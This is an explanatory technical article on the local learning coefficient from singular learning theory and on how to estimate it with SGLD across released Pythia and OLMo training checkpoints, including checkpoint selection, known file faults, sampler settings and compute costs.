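# Estimating the local learning coefficient along the training runs of open language models

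## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly training data constrain a neural network's parameters near a particular setting. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameter settings can give identical predictions. Researchers have estimated the LLC at many points during the training of small networks and interpreted its rises and falls as stages of learning. The developers of open language models such as Pythia and OLMo publish parameters saved at many points in training, so others can try the same measurement on larger models.

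A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and it is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in the text. Each training step computes the loss on a small batch of text, works out which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves them all slightly. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and most networks are trained with it or a close variant. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters saved after a given step.

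Pythia and OLMo are transformers, which keep one vector per token position. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, and an MLP (a small neural network) processes each position separately. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, count 144 of these components in Pythia-1B, which has eight heads and one MLP in each of its 16 layers.

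Many settings of these parameters compute the same function. Swapping two neurons inside an MLP layer, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged. A smaller example is a model that multiplies its input x by the sum of two parameters, u + v. Raising u by 0.3 and lowering v by 0.3 doesn't change the output. The data can determine only the sum, so one of the two dimensions is free. The LLC makes this kind of counting exact.

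### The volume law

Take a setting w₀ at which the loss L has a local minimum, so that no small change of the parameters lowers it. (L here is the population loss, the average over the whole distribution that the data come from, not over a finite sample.) Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by measuring how much room there is around w₀ for settings that do almost as well. Draw a small ball around w₀, pick a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

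V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC at w₀, the whole number m ≥ 1 is the local multiplicity, and c is a positive constant. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so plenty of nearby settings are nearly as good as w₀.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) quotes the theorem that a law of this form holds for any non-negative analytic function (one that equals its power series near each point). The proof uses Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a deep result in algebraic geometry, and also shows that λ is always rational.

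In the simplest case, the loss rises quadratically in every direction, so a parameter can move a distance proportional to √ε while the loss stays within ε of its minimum. With d parameters, these distances multiply to give a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The data then pin down all d parameters, and each direction contributes 1/2 to λ. If the loss rises only as the fourth power along some direction, the parameter can move by about ε^(1/4), and that direction contributes 1/4. Along an unused direction, the parameter can move right across the ball whatever ε is, and the contribution is 0. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, for which λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, compared with 3/2 if all three terms were quadratic.

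Three models, each with two parameters u and v, illustrate the difference numerically. In all of them, the correct output is always 0, the loss is the mean squared error, and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1. Areas are measured within the square where u and v run from −1 to 1.

| Prediction | Excess loss | λ at u = v = 0 | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Shrinks by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
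| u x₁ + v x₂ | u² + v² | 1 | 0.0314 | 0.000314 | 100 |
| (u + v) x | (u + v)² | 1/2 | 0.39 | 0.040 | 9.8 |
| u v² x | u² v⁴ | 1/4 | 2.13 | 0.76 | 2.8 |

By the leading term of the law, cutting ε by a factor of 100 should shrink the area by a factor of 100^λ, which is 100, 10 and about 3.2 for the three models. The first model obeys this exactly because its low-loss region is a disc of area πε. The second region is a strip along the line u = −v, and the third is a cross with flared arms. The 2.8 in the last row falls short of 3.2 because λ describes the limit as ε goes to 0, and 0.01 isn't small enough for this loss. Cutting ε by another factor of 100 shrinks the area by a factor of 3.05. Any practical measurement has to use a finite tolerance, so it can be off for the same reason.

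Counting direction by direction fails for the third model because its parameters multiply. When the loss is a product of even powers, the contributions don't add, and the highest power alone sets the exponent, which is 1/4 here. If two coordinates share the highest power, as in u²v², then λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the volume gains a factor of −log ε. Resolution of singularities extends this to other losses by changing coordinates until the loss looks like such a product everywhere (with a correction for how much the change stretches volume).

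The LLC is local, so two parameter settings can compute the same function and have different LLCs. The third model predicts 0 for every input both at the origin and at u = 0, v = 1. At the origin λ is 1/4, but near the second point the excess loss is roughly u², so λ is 1/2 there.

Valleys in the loss can have different widths but the same λ, so λ does not measure width. For example, the loss 100u² + v² is much steeper than u² + v², but λ is 1 for both, and the steepness changes only the constant c. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth, invertible change of variables alters λ, provided the loss is rewritten in the new variables. They also interpret λ as about the number of further bits of precision needed in specifying the parameters to halve the error again, once the error is small.

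In that sense λ measures complexity relative to a particular model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived regression whose single parameter w puts weight w⁸ on the identity function and 1 − w⁸ on a random lookup table. The learning coefficient is 1/2 when the true function is the identity and 1/16 when it is the lookup table, so the lookup table is simpler for this model to implement, even though it is by far the more complicated function. A high λ at a checkpoint is therefore not enough on its own to conclude that the model has learned something intricate.

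### Why the theory leads one to expect stages

Singular learning theory studies Bayesian learning, which spreads weight over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. Bayesian learning starts from a prior distribution of weight and, after n data points, multiplies the weight at each setting w by exp(−n Lₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those points, to get the posterior. The aim is to find which region of parameter space holds most of the posterior weight at a given n.

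A rough calculation gives the answer. Near a minimum w₀, a setting whose excess loss is well above 1/n has lost nearly all its weight relative to w₀, and one whose excess loss is below 1/n has kept most of it. The region that still counts is therefore the one with tolerance ε = 1/n, and by the volume law its size is about n^(−λ). Its total weight is about exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm (natural logarithms throughout) gives the local free energy, for which Watanabe proved the precise version:

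F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The region with the lowest F holds most of the posterior probability. The first term of F increases with loss and the second with complexity, and the first grows much faster with n. The posterior therefore concentrates on a simple solution with higher loss when there is little data, and shifts to a more complex one with lower loss once there is enough.

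Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A and an LLC 10 higher. B's lower loss gives it an advantage of 0.01n, and its higher LLC gives it a penalty of 10 log n. At n = 1,000, the advantage is 10 and the penalty is 69, so A is favored. The two are equal, at about 91, when n is about 9,100. At n = 20,000, the advantage is 200 and the penalty is 99, so B is favored.

The changeover is also abrupt. Five hundred data points before the odds are even, they favor A by roughly 85 to 1, and five hundred data points after, they favor B by about as much. Only n changes over this range, while the losses and LLCs of A and B stay fixed. We expect stages because a learner that follows the posterior would spend a long time in one solution and then switch quickly to another, with the loss dropping and the LLC jumping at the switch.

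At least one study has checked the prediction in full. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its solutions look like regular polygons, with one corner for each input that the network represents. The paper derives a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7 for the pentagon, and a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5 for the hexagon. With an estimate of the bounded terms included, the formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at n = 601, and direct sampling of the posterior showed the switch between n = 600 and n = 700.

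This is good agreement for a formula that strictly holds only as n goes to infinity, but it depends heavily on the bounded terms. Without them the same equation gives about 445, so at small n the two leading terms alone do not reliably predict where a switch occurs.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient training

The last section concerns a posterior that shifts as the number of data points grows. In a training run, SGD instead moves a single parameter setting step by step. The trade-off between loss and complexity is a theorem about the posterior, and applying it to training runs is an empirical conjecture. Lau and colleagues write that the LLC's role in biasing a learner toward some solutions is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it carries over to SGD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as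 verified for Bayesian learning in small models and "conjecturally related" to stagewise learning under SGD.

The usual argument for linking SGD to the Bayesian posterior is that each step uses a random batch, and the right kind of noise makes the parameters visit each setting roughly in proportion to its posterior weight. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists the conditions for this as small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise that varies slowly across parameter space and can be treated as equally strong in every direction. Even then, the match is with the distribution that SGD would reach if it ran long enough to settle, whereas training stages occur before that. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) calls the relation between SGD's dynamics and the Bayesian picture unclear, and tries to connect them for late training under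 its own assumptions.

When Chen and colleagues trained the polygon network with SGD, the loss sat on plateaus that matched their catalogue of solutions, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop in loss, as the theory would suggest. They proposed that every such jump in training corresponds to a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, and their analysis supported this for all the jumps they saw except possibly two. However, not every Bayesian transition appears in SGD training. They never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the runs used 1,000 data points and the posterior makes that switch at about 600. Chen and colleagues point out that two solutions may lie far apart or have a high ridge of loss between them. SGD has to travel through the region between the solutions, even when the posterior can shift its weight directly from one to the other.

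Falls in the LLC are harder to explain as Bayesian transitions. In the standard transition, λ rises because the solution with lower loss is more complex. If one solution has both a lower loss and a lower λ, the leading terms give it the lower free energy at every n, so no transition occurs as n grows. Yet Hoogland and colleagues found stretches of transformer training in which the estimated LLC falls. They note that lowering λ at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, so a fall doesn't contradict the formula, but they leave a full theoretical account as an open problem.

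The definition is also difficult to apply to checkpoints from the middle of training, because the LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss and these checkpoints are generally not local minima. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the current practice, which is to treat the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a separate small Bayesian model and sample parameter settings from it, with a pull that keeps them close to the checkpoint. This yields an LLC estimate at every checkpoint, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a true LLC exists there for the estimate to approximate. Estimates for large transformers also can't be checked against a known value because, as Urdshals and colleagues note, nobody knows the true LLC of such a model, even at the end of its training.

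## Choosing a released training run and its checkpoints

Estimating the LLC at one checkpoint requires the checkpoint's weights and a sample of the training text, because the LLC is defined using the average loss over that text. Plotting it over training requires weights from many steps, closely spaced wherever the model changes quickly.

It also helps to know the order of the training data. If the curve bends at step 40,000, a researcher can check whether the model was trained on unusual text at that point. They can also resume training from a checkpoint and change only one thing. *Studying how models learn* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes such an experiment on OLMo, which Ai2 develops. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues restarted training from early, middle and late checkpoints and inserted new facts roughly every 100 steps, keeping the rest of each batch the same.

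A good release also documents restarts and numerical precision. Developers sometimes restart a run after a hardware failure or a jump in the loss, and changing settings at the restart can change the shape of the learning coefficient curve. 16-bit numbers keep only two or three significant digits of each weight, so a sampler that takes small steps should work on a 32-bit copy. Otherwise, rounding will erase some of the steps.

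### Pythia's schedule and its gaps

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) comes close to meeting all of these needs. The team released models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and trained each size twice, once on the Pile (a public collection of English text) and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. They trained all sizes on the same data in the same order, and published a script that rebuilds the batch for any step.

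Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. A run lasts 143,000 steps, or just under 300 billion tokens, and has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and 143 at the multiples of 1,000 from 1,000 to 143,000.

The standard Pile is long enough that models trained on it never finish one pass. The deduplicated copy has only about 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it start a second pass at about step 98,700. Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that the second pass hurts benchmark scores. Training on repeated text could still affect an LLC curve, and using the standard models avoids this problem.

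Step 512 is at 1.07 billion tokens, step 1,000 at 2.10 billion and step 2,000 at 4.19 billion. Several known events of early training fall between these points. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that models start to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000. It also cites earlier work in which induction heads form at about 2.5 billion tokens and various circuits appear between 2 and 10 billion. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, and a circuit is a set of components that carry out a computation together.

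At Pythia's batch size, 2.5 billion tokens is about step 1,190. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) reports that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises until step 1,430. If the LLC estimate rises between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the cause could be either the new heads or the end of this warm-up, and no released checkpoint separates the two. A brief fall and recovery in the same interval wouldn't show up. This matters because Hoogland and colleagues found falls in the LLC during the training of small transformers.

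Retraining can fill the gap, but it produces a different run. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, published a retrained Pythia-160M with checkpoints every 50 steps from step 100 to 3,000. The retrained and official deduplicated models agree least in the part of training where extra checkpoints are most needed. Their losses on held-out text differ by 0.287 at step 1,000, but by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onward.

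Starting from the official weights doesn't solve this either. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a personal write-up, describes training the deduplicated Pythia-70M from its released step-0 checkpoint on the right data. The cosine similarity between the new and released weights (1 means they point in the same direction) was 0.9999 at step 128 but only 0.933 at step 1,000. A likely cause is that different hardware setups add up gradients in different orders, and the resulting rounding differences grow during training.

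### Faults in the released files

Wang and colleagues found that the Pythia-1B checkpoint for step 116,000 contains weights from a different run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 nearly match each other, but those at step 116,000 differ from both. The error dates from the first upload, and users can't repair it. An LLC curve loses only one point, because the estimator treats each checkpoint separately. But Wang and colleagues studied changes between checkpoints, so they had to discard every measurement whose window included that step.

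The public training log for Pythia-1B also comes in three pieces, from a chain of restarts. It begins at step 2,001, so it doesn't cover the period when induction heads form. The pieces overlap by 49 steps, and the losses in the overlaps agree to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which suggests that the restarts didn't disturb training. The log for Pythia-410M joins two runs at step 35,000, where the overlapping losses differ by as much as 0.019. The difference is small, but a bend near step 35,000 in this model's curves may be an effect of the join.

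Pythia-1B also differs from the other sizes in numerical precision. According to a copy of the developers' README on Ecosyste.ms, they trained every other size in the 16-bit format fp16, but switched to bf16 for this one after a loss spike late in training that they couldn't resolve. The bf16 format covers a wider range of magnitudes than fp16 but rounds more coarsely. A difference between the 1B curve and those of neighbouring sizes may therefore not be an effect of size.

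The standard Pythia-2.8B has a worse fault, according to the reproduction write-up. Its single-file weights are the same at every checkpoint, and its split-file weights are copies of the deduplicated model's weights at the same step. A researcher whose software loads the single files would get a flat LLC curve, while one whose software loads the split files would get the deduplicated model's curve. The deduplicated 2.8B has intact weights, but in the author's tests it looked more like a model trained on the standard Pile. The author calls this "convincing but not conclusive" and adds that EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, is fixing the corrupt files.

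*Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports the same 2.8B fault and recommends hashing every checkpoint (a hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents) and requiring all hashes within a run to differ. This catches the repeated single-file weights. It would miss the copied split files, which differ from step to step, unless the researcher also compares their hashes with the deduplicated model's. It would also miss step 116,000 of the 1B model, whose contents are wrong but unique, though measuring the distance between neighbouring checkpoints would catch that error.

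Small Pythia models also degrade during training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy drops between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all the sizes they tested except 410M, and most in the smallest. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) compares each layer's outputs during training with its outputs at the end, on a scale where 1 means full similarity. After 20% of training, the average score was 0.8 for MLPs and 0.7 for attention in the 2.8B model, but about 0.5 for both in the 70M and 160M models. The smaller models' weight matrices also continued to lose effective rank, meaning that they spread their output over fewer directions. That might free some parameters and lower the LLC, though this is a guess. A late bend in a 70M model's LLC curve could come from this degradation and may not appear in larger models.

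### Extra seeds

Pythia has one run per size and dataset, so a feature of a curve could be due to the model size or just to that particular run. PolyPythias adds nine runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), all trained on the standard Pile with the same 154 checkpoint steps. Each run has a new random seed, which changes both the initial weights and the batches. The code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so the sequences themselves also differ between seeds. EleutherAI's model page *pythia 160m seed1* links to the shuffled data order for each seed. Comparing these runs can't separate the effect of initialization from the effect of the data.

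Seeds 3 and 4 at 410M had loss spikes and ended as outliers in accuracy. The original runs at the two smallest sizes, 14M and 31M, also need care. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* page warns that before February 27, 2026, the same address held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile. An unsigned web note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, reports the same mix-up for 31M and says the published seed comparisons used both deduplicated models as seed 0. If so, seed 0 at these sizes differs from the other nine seeds in its data as well as its seed. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection fits this account, since it lists the deduplicated 14M model beside seeds 1 to 9.

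### OLMo and training in phases

OLMo models train on far more text than Pythia models. Ai2's *OLMo 2* page lists up to 5 trillion tokens for the 7B and 13B models and up to 6 trillion for the 32B, with open data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Each checkpoint name includes the step and the token count. For the 1B model, step 140,000 corresponds to 294 billion tokens. Ai2 released additional early checkpoints as *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, where step 20,000 corresponds to 42 billion tokens. Both give about 2.1 million tokens per step, so a given step number represents about the same number of training tokens as in Pythia.

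The checkpoint names also mark two stages of training. The first is ordinary pretraining. In the second, the developers train several separate runs, called "ingredients", and average their weights to make a "soup". An LLC curve therefore splits into one branch per ingredient at the start of the second stage, and the averaged model isn't on any of these branches.

Later releases kept the multi-stage approach. Ai2's *Olmo 3* came out in November 2025, and Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes checkpoints from the whole training process, along with all the data and code. Ai2 (2026) followed it with Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model that mixes attention with recurrent layers (which carry a running summary of the text) and was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens. It mostly reuses the training setup of Olmo 3 7B, but Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* lists a different learning-rate schedule,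 so a difference between the two models' LLC curves could come from the architecture or the schedule. The paper *Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill, Li and colleagues, links to the training logs and to separate code for pretraining, mid-training and long-context training, which help to locate the boundaries between stages.

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced the newest suite in November 2026. It follows Pythia's example with five model sizes, from 275M to 2.7B parameters. Pretraining uses 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on model size. Mid-training adds 100 billion curated tokens, and a long-context phase uses another 100 billion to extend the context to 64,000 tokens. The suite has 1,707 checkpoints, generally one every 1,000 steps (every 5,000 during the long-context phase for all but the largest model). It has none within the first 1,000 steps, where Pythia has ten. Four-fifths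 of the layers are recurrent, so the architecture could explain a failure to reproduce findings from small transformers.

A change of training phase can shift the LLC curve even if the model learns nothing new. New training text changes the loss that defines the LLC, so the same weights can have different LLCs on the old and new text. A researcher can measure this effect by running the estimator on the last pretraining checkpoint with each kind of text. Any difference beyond sampling error comes from the data. Longer contexts also change the loss, because the average then includes predictions with much more preceding text, so the estimator should use the same sequence length before and after the phase change. A falling learning rate is harder to allow for. It reduces the noise in the weights and lets the model settle at a lower loss, which could also shift the estimate.

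### Twenty checkpoints for a first pass

The standard Pythia-410M run is a sensible choice for a first attempt. Its training has one phase and never repeats the data. 410M is the only size in PolyPythias without the late drop in accuracy, and there are nine more runs to compare it with. The main drawback is the join in the log at step 35,000.

| Steps | Tokens | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Shows what the estimator returns before any learning |
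| 64, 128, 256, 512 | 0.13 to 1.07 billion | Covers the warm-up and the start of gender agreement |
| 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 | 2.10 to 10.5 billion | Uses every checkpoint in the range where known circuits form |
| 7,000, 10,000 | 14.7 and 21.0 billion | Follows the curve out of the early period |
| 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 | 41.9 to 83.9 billion | Places a point on each side of the log join |
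| 60,000, 80,000, 100,000, 120,000, 143,000 | 126 to 300 billion | Tracks slow late change |

Diehl Martinez and colleagues used 27 checkpoints: step 0, every power of two up to 512, step 1,000, and every 10,000 steps from 3,000 to 143,000. That suits a study of how layers settle over a whole run, but it includes only two checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 5,000. The schedule above omits most checkpoints from the first 64 steps, which cover only 134 million tokens, and includes more from the period when circuits appear.

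The checkpoints at steps 60,000 and 80,000 also serve as a control. Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, accuracy in models with 2.8B or more parameters starts to depend on how often the relevant terms occur in the training data. This effect is largely absent in smaller models, so a bend in Pythia-410M's curve there would need a different explanation. The same schedule works for Pythia-1B because its 20 steps don't include 116,000.

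The 20 files take up about 16 gigabytes, according to the storage figures from Wang and colleagues. Computing the loss of all 20 checkpoints on one fixed batch before running the sampler takes very little compute and may reveal a mislabelled file. If the LLC curve bends after step 5,000, a second pass can add the released checkpoints on either side of the bend. The first pass already uses every released checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 5,000, so a closer look at that range requires retraining.

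## Running the estimator on one checkpoint

Nobody can directly measure the volume of low-loss settings in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead draw random parameter settings near the checkpoint, with low-loss settings more likely than high-loss ones, and compute how much the loss rises on average. Their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

where w* is the checkpoint and E[L(w)] is the average loss when w follows the distribution

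p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

L now means the average loss on a sample of n data points, since the population loss is unknown. The inverse temperature nβ is the weight on the loss. With β = 1, the first term gives the Bayesian posterior from the first section, and a smaller β lets the draws reach settings with higher loss. The second term pulls the draws towards the checkpoint, because they could otherwise drift to a different solution. The weight γ on this term is the localisation strength, and ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the checkpoint.

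The volume law explains why the average excess loss recovers λ. Suppose the checkpoint is at a minimum, the pull is negligible and the multiplicity is 1. The volume of settings with excess loss below K is proportional to K^λ, so the volume between K and K + dK is proportional to K^(λ−1) dK. The distribution weights that volume by exp(−nβK). The excess loss of a draw therefore follows a gamma distribution with shape λ and rate nβ. Its mean is λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ.

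In this idealised case, every value of nβ gives the same answer. The theory for finite samples singles out β = 1/log n, because n times the average loss then matches the free energy, nL + λ log n, to leading order. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the soft pull leaves λ unchanged for suitable γ, but they haven't proved it.

A single direction shows what the pull does. If the loss rises as ½hu² at distance u from the checkpoint, the draws have variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the direction contributes

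½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to the full ½ if nβh is much larger than γ, and close to 0 if it is much smaller. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction with curvature h = 10 contributes ¼.

### The procedure

Lau and colleagues draw the settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps. One estimate goes as follows:

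1. Compute L(w*) on a fixed sample of text. Urdshals and colleagues use 8 batches of 32 sequences for Pythia, or about 524,000 tokens. Any error here gets multiplied by nβ, so at nβ = 30 a baseline that is 0.01 too low adds 0.3 to the estimate.
2. Start several chains at w*, each with its own random seed.
3. Take a batch of text, compute its loss and gradient, and record the loss.
4. Change the parameters by Δw = −(η/2) [nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η ξ, where η is the step size and ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The gradient term lowers the loss, the γ term pulls the chain back to the checkpoint, and the noise scatters it.
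5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few hundred times or more. Discard the early part of each chain (the burn-in), during which the loss is still climbing from its value at the checkpoint.
6. Average the remaining losses in each chain, subtract L(w*) and multiply by nβ. Compare the chains, and average them if they agree.

The same step size η has to work in every direction. In a direction with curvature h, each update shrinks the chain's displacement by a fraction a = (η/2)(nβh + γ) before adding noise. The chain takes about 1/a updates to settle. Its variance is then too large by a factor of 1/(1 − a/2), so a large step inflates the estimate. If a exceeds 2, each update overshoots by more than the last and the chain diverges. The direction with the highest curvature therefore limits η, and the chain may then need very many updates to settle in directions with low curvature.

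The estimates have been accurate where they could be checked. Deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, have a known learning coefficient, and Lau and colleagues' estimates tracked it in networks of up to 100 million parameters. On a small nonlinear network, SGLD agreed with a slower sampler that corrects for numerical errors. But the convergence theorems for SGLD assume conditions such as shrinking steps and long chains, and Urdshals and colleagues note that some of the theorems' technical conditions fail for neural networks.

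### The preconditioned form

For Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues use preconditioned SGLD, which gives each parameter its own step size based on the recent size of its gradient. The usual update for parameter i is

Δwᵢ = −(η/2) Gᵢ [nβ ∂L/∂wᵢ + γ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)] + √(η Gᵢ) ξᵢ, with Gᵢ = 1/(√Vᵢ + δ).

Vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with larger gradients therefore get smaller steps. This reduces the conflict between steep and shallow directions, at least when they line up with individual parameters.

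If Gᵢ stays fixed and the noise scales with √Gᵢ, the preconditioned sampler has the same target distribution as plain SGLD. Lau and colleagues print a preconditioned update without that scaling. Taken literally, their update would divide a quadratic direction's contribution by Gᵢ. If Gᵢ changes as the chain moves, the sampler also needs a correction term, and omitting it adds some bias.

Lau and colleagues tested preconditioning on a small network by multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant, which leaves the predictions unchanged. With a preconditioner set by hand, the estimate stayed the same as they varied the constant over eight orders of magnitude. Plain SGLD would have needed impractically small steps.

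### Published settings

| Study and model | nβ | γ | Step size | Chains × updates | Batch size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks, about 100M parameters | 72,400 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 updates | 500 |
| Same study, two-layer transformer, 3.4M | β = 1/log 100 | 100 | 10⁻³ | 20 × 200 | not given |
| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia 14M to 410M | 30 | 300 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 200 | 32 |
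| Same study, Pythia 1B to 6.9B | 30 | 300 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 100 | 32 |
| Ji and colleagues, Pythia-1B, whole model | 1.77 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 210 | 8 |
| Same study, one MLP | 1.77 | 0.025 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 160 | 8 |
| Same study, one attention head | 1.77 | 0.012 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 160 | 8 |

The step sizes for Pythia are 10⁻³ at 14M, 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 31M and 70M, 10⁻⁴ at 160M and 410M, 3 × 10⁻⁵ at 1B and 1.4B, 10⁻⁵ at 2.8B, and 3 × 10⁻⁶ at 6.9B. These are for the preconditioned sampler, so they can't be copied into plain SGLD, which the other rows use.

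The rows also use different losses. Urdshals and colleagues average over every token in 2,048-token stretches of the Pile. Ji and colleagues use 128-token strings of brackets and count the loss only where the next token is a closing bracket, about a third of positions, but divide by the total number of positions. The weight on each scored prediction, already low at an nβ of 1.77, is therefore about a third of what it would be if they divided by the scored positions alone.

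The Pythia estimates use chains of 100 or 200 updates, whereas the estimator matched known values on deep linear networks after 50,000, with the first 90% discarded as burn-in. Lau and colleagues warn that larger models tend to need smaller steps and therefore more of them. In the Pythia settings, both the step size and the number of updates fall as the models grow, so a difference between two sizes could come partly from the sampler. Urdshals and colleagues use the same settings for all of a model's checkpoints and compare those checkpoints with one another.

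Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss, a quick check on how local the draws are. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates on the order of hundreds. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the draws' loss is on average 3.3 nats per token higher than the checkpoint's (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Guessing uniformly among Pythia-1B's 50,304 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. The volume law describes the limit of tiny loss increases, and these draws are far from that limit.

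### What an estimate costs

A single estimate for Pythia-6.9B takes about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory. All 154 checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours, and the 20-checkpoint schedule from the previous section would take 70. Trying every combination of three values each for nβ, γ and the step size on one checkpoint requires 27 estimates, or about 95 hours.

At this size, the sampler processes 26 million tokens per estimate (4 chains, 100 updates, 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens), the same number as 12.5 steps of Pythia's training. Estimates at all 154 checkpoints would process about 1.3% of the tokens used in the original run. If the time is proportional to parameters times tokens, an estimate for Pythia-410M takes roughly 25 minutes, and the 20-checkpoint schedule takes about 8 hours.

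Memory is a tighter limit. The parameters of the 6.9B model take up 27.6 GB as 32-bit numbers. Preconditioned SGLD also stores three arrays of the same size: the gradient, the running average of squared gradients, and a copy of the original checkpoint, toward which the sampler pulls the parameters. Together, the four arrays take up about 110 GB before the model processes any text.

### Software

DevInterp, an open-source Python library from the research group Timaeus, provides an SGLD-based LLC estimator. Ji and colleagues ran the optimizer from a library by Snell and colleagues (2026), which they treat as the reference implementation. They give its settings as γ = 100 and nβ = n/log n.

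Any implementation needs care over what n counts. Ji and colleagues set n to the 5,475 closing brackets that they scored, which gives nβ = n/log n = 636. For the baseline sample of Urdshals and colleagues, n/log n would be 46 if n counted the 256 sequences and about 39,800 if it counted tokens. It is therefore safer to set nβ, γ and the step size explicitly, rather than rely on defaults, and to record them with the library version.

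The model loader can also affect the estimate. Urdshals and colleagues load Pythia through TransformerLens, an interpretability library that folds the weights of each normalisation layer into the next linear layer. Folding doesn't change the predictions, but the noise and the pull then act on different coordinates, so estimates with and without it may differ.

### Failures that show up in the output

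A diverging chain is the easiest failure to spot, because its loss shoots up or turns into "not a number". The usual remedy is a smaller step size. Lau and colleagues recommend a check from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which accepts or rejects each proposed step to correct numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but a researcher can still compute the acceptance probability on, say, every twentieth one. Lau and colleagues aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower value means that the step size is too large. (Their appendix advises increasing the step size in that case, which contradicts its own explanation.)

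A loss trace that never levels off means the chain hasn't settled. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can indicate that the coefficient is seriously underestimated. In Ji and colleagues' runs on single components, the mean loss was higher in the second half of the retained draws than in the first in 90.5% of cases. This is unsurprising given their settings. With γ = 0.012 and a step size of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, the pull toward the checkpoint would by itself need almost 7 million updates to settle a chain, and theirs ran for 160. With Lau and colleagues' small-transformer settings, the pull needs about 20 updates.

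The choice of burn-in affects the result. Ji and colleagues report averages over all updates. Using only the last 60 draws raised the estimates, by a median factor of 1.89 among those above 0.1, but barely changed the ranking of components (median correlation 0.994). They therefore describe their numbers as responses to a finite sampling run.

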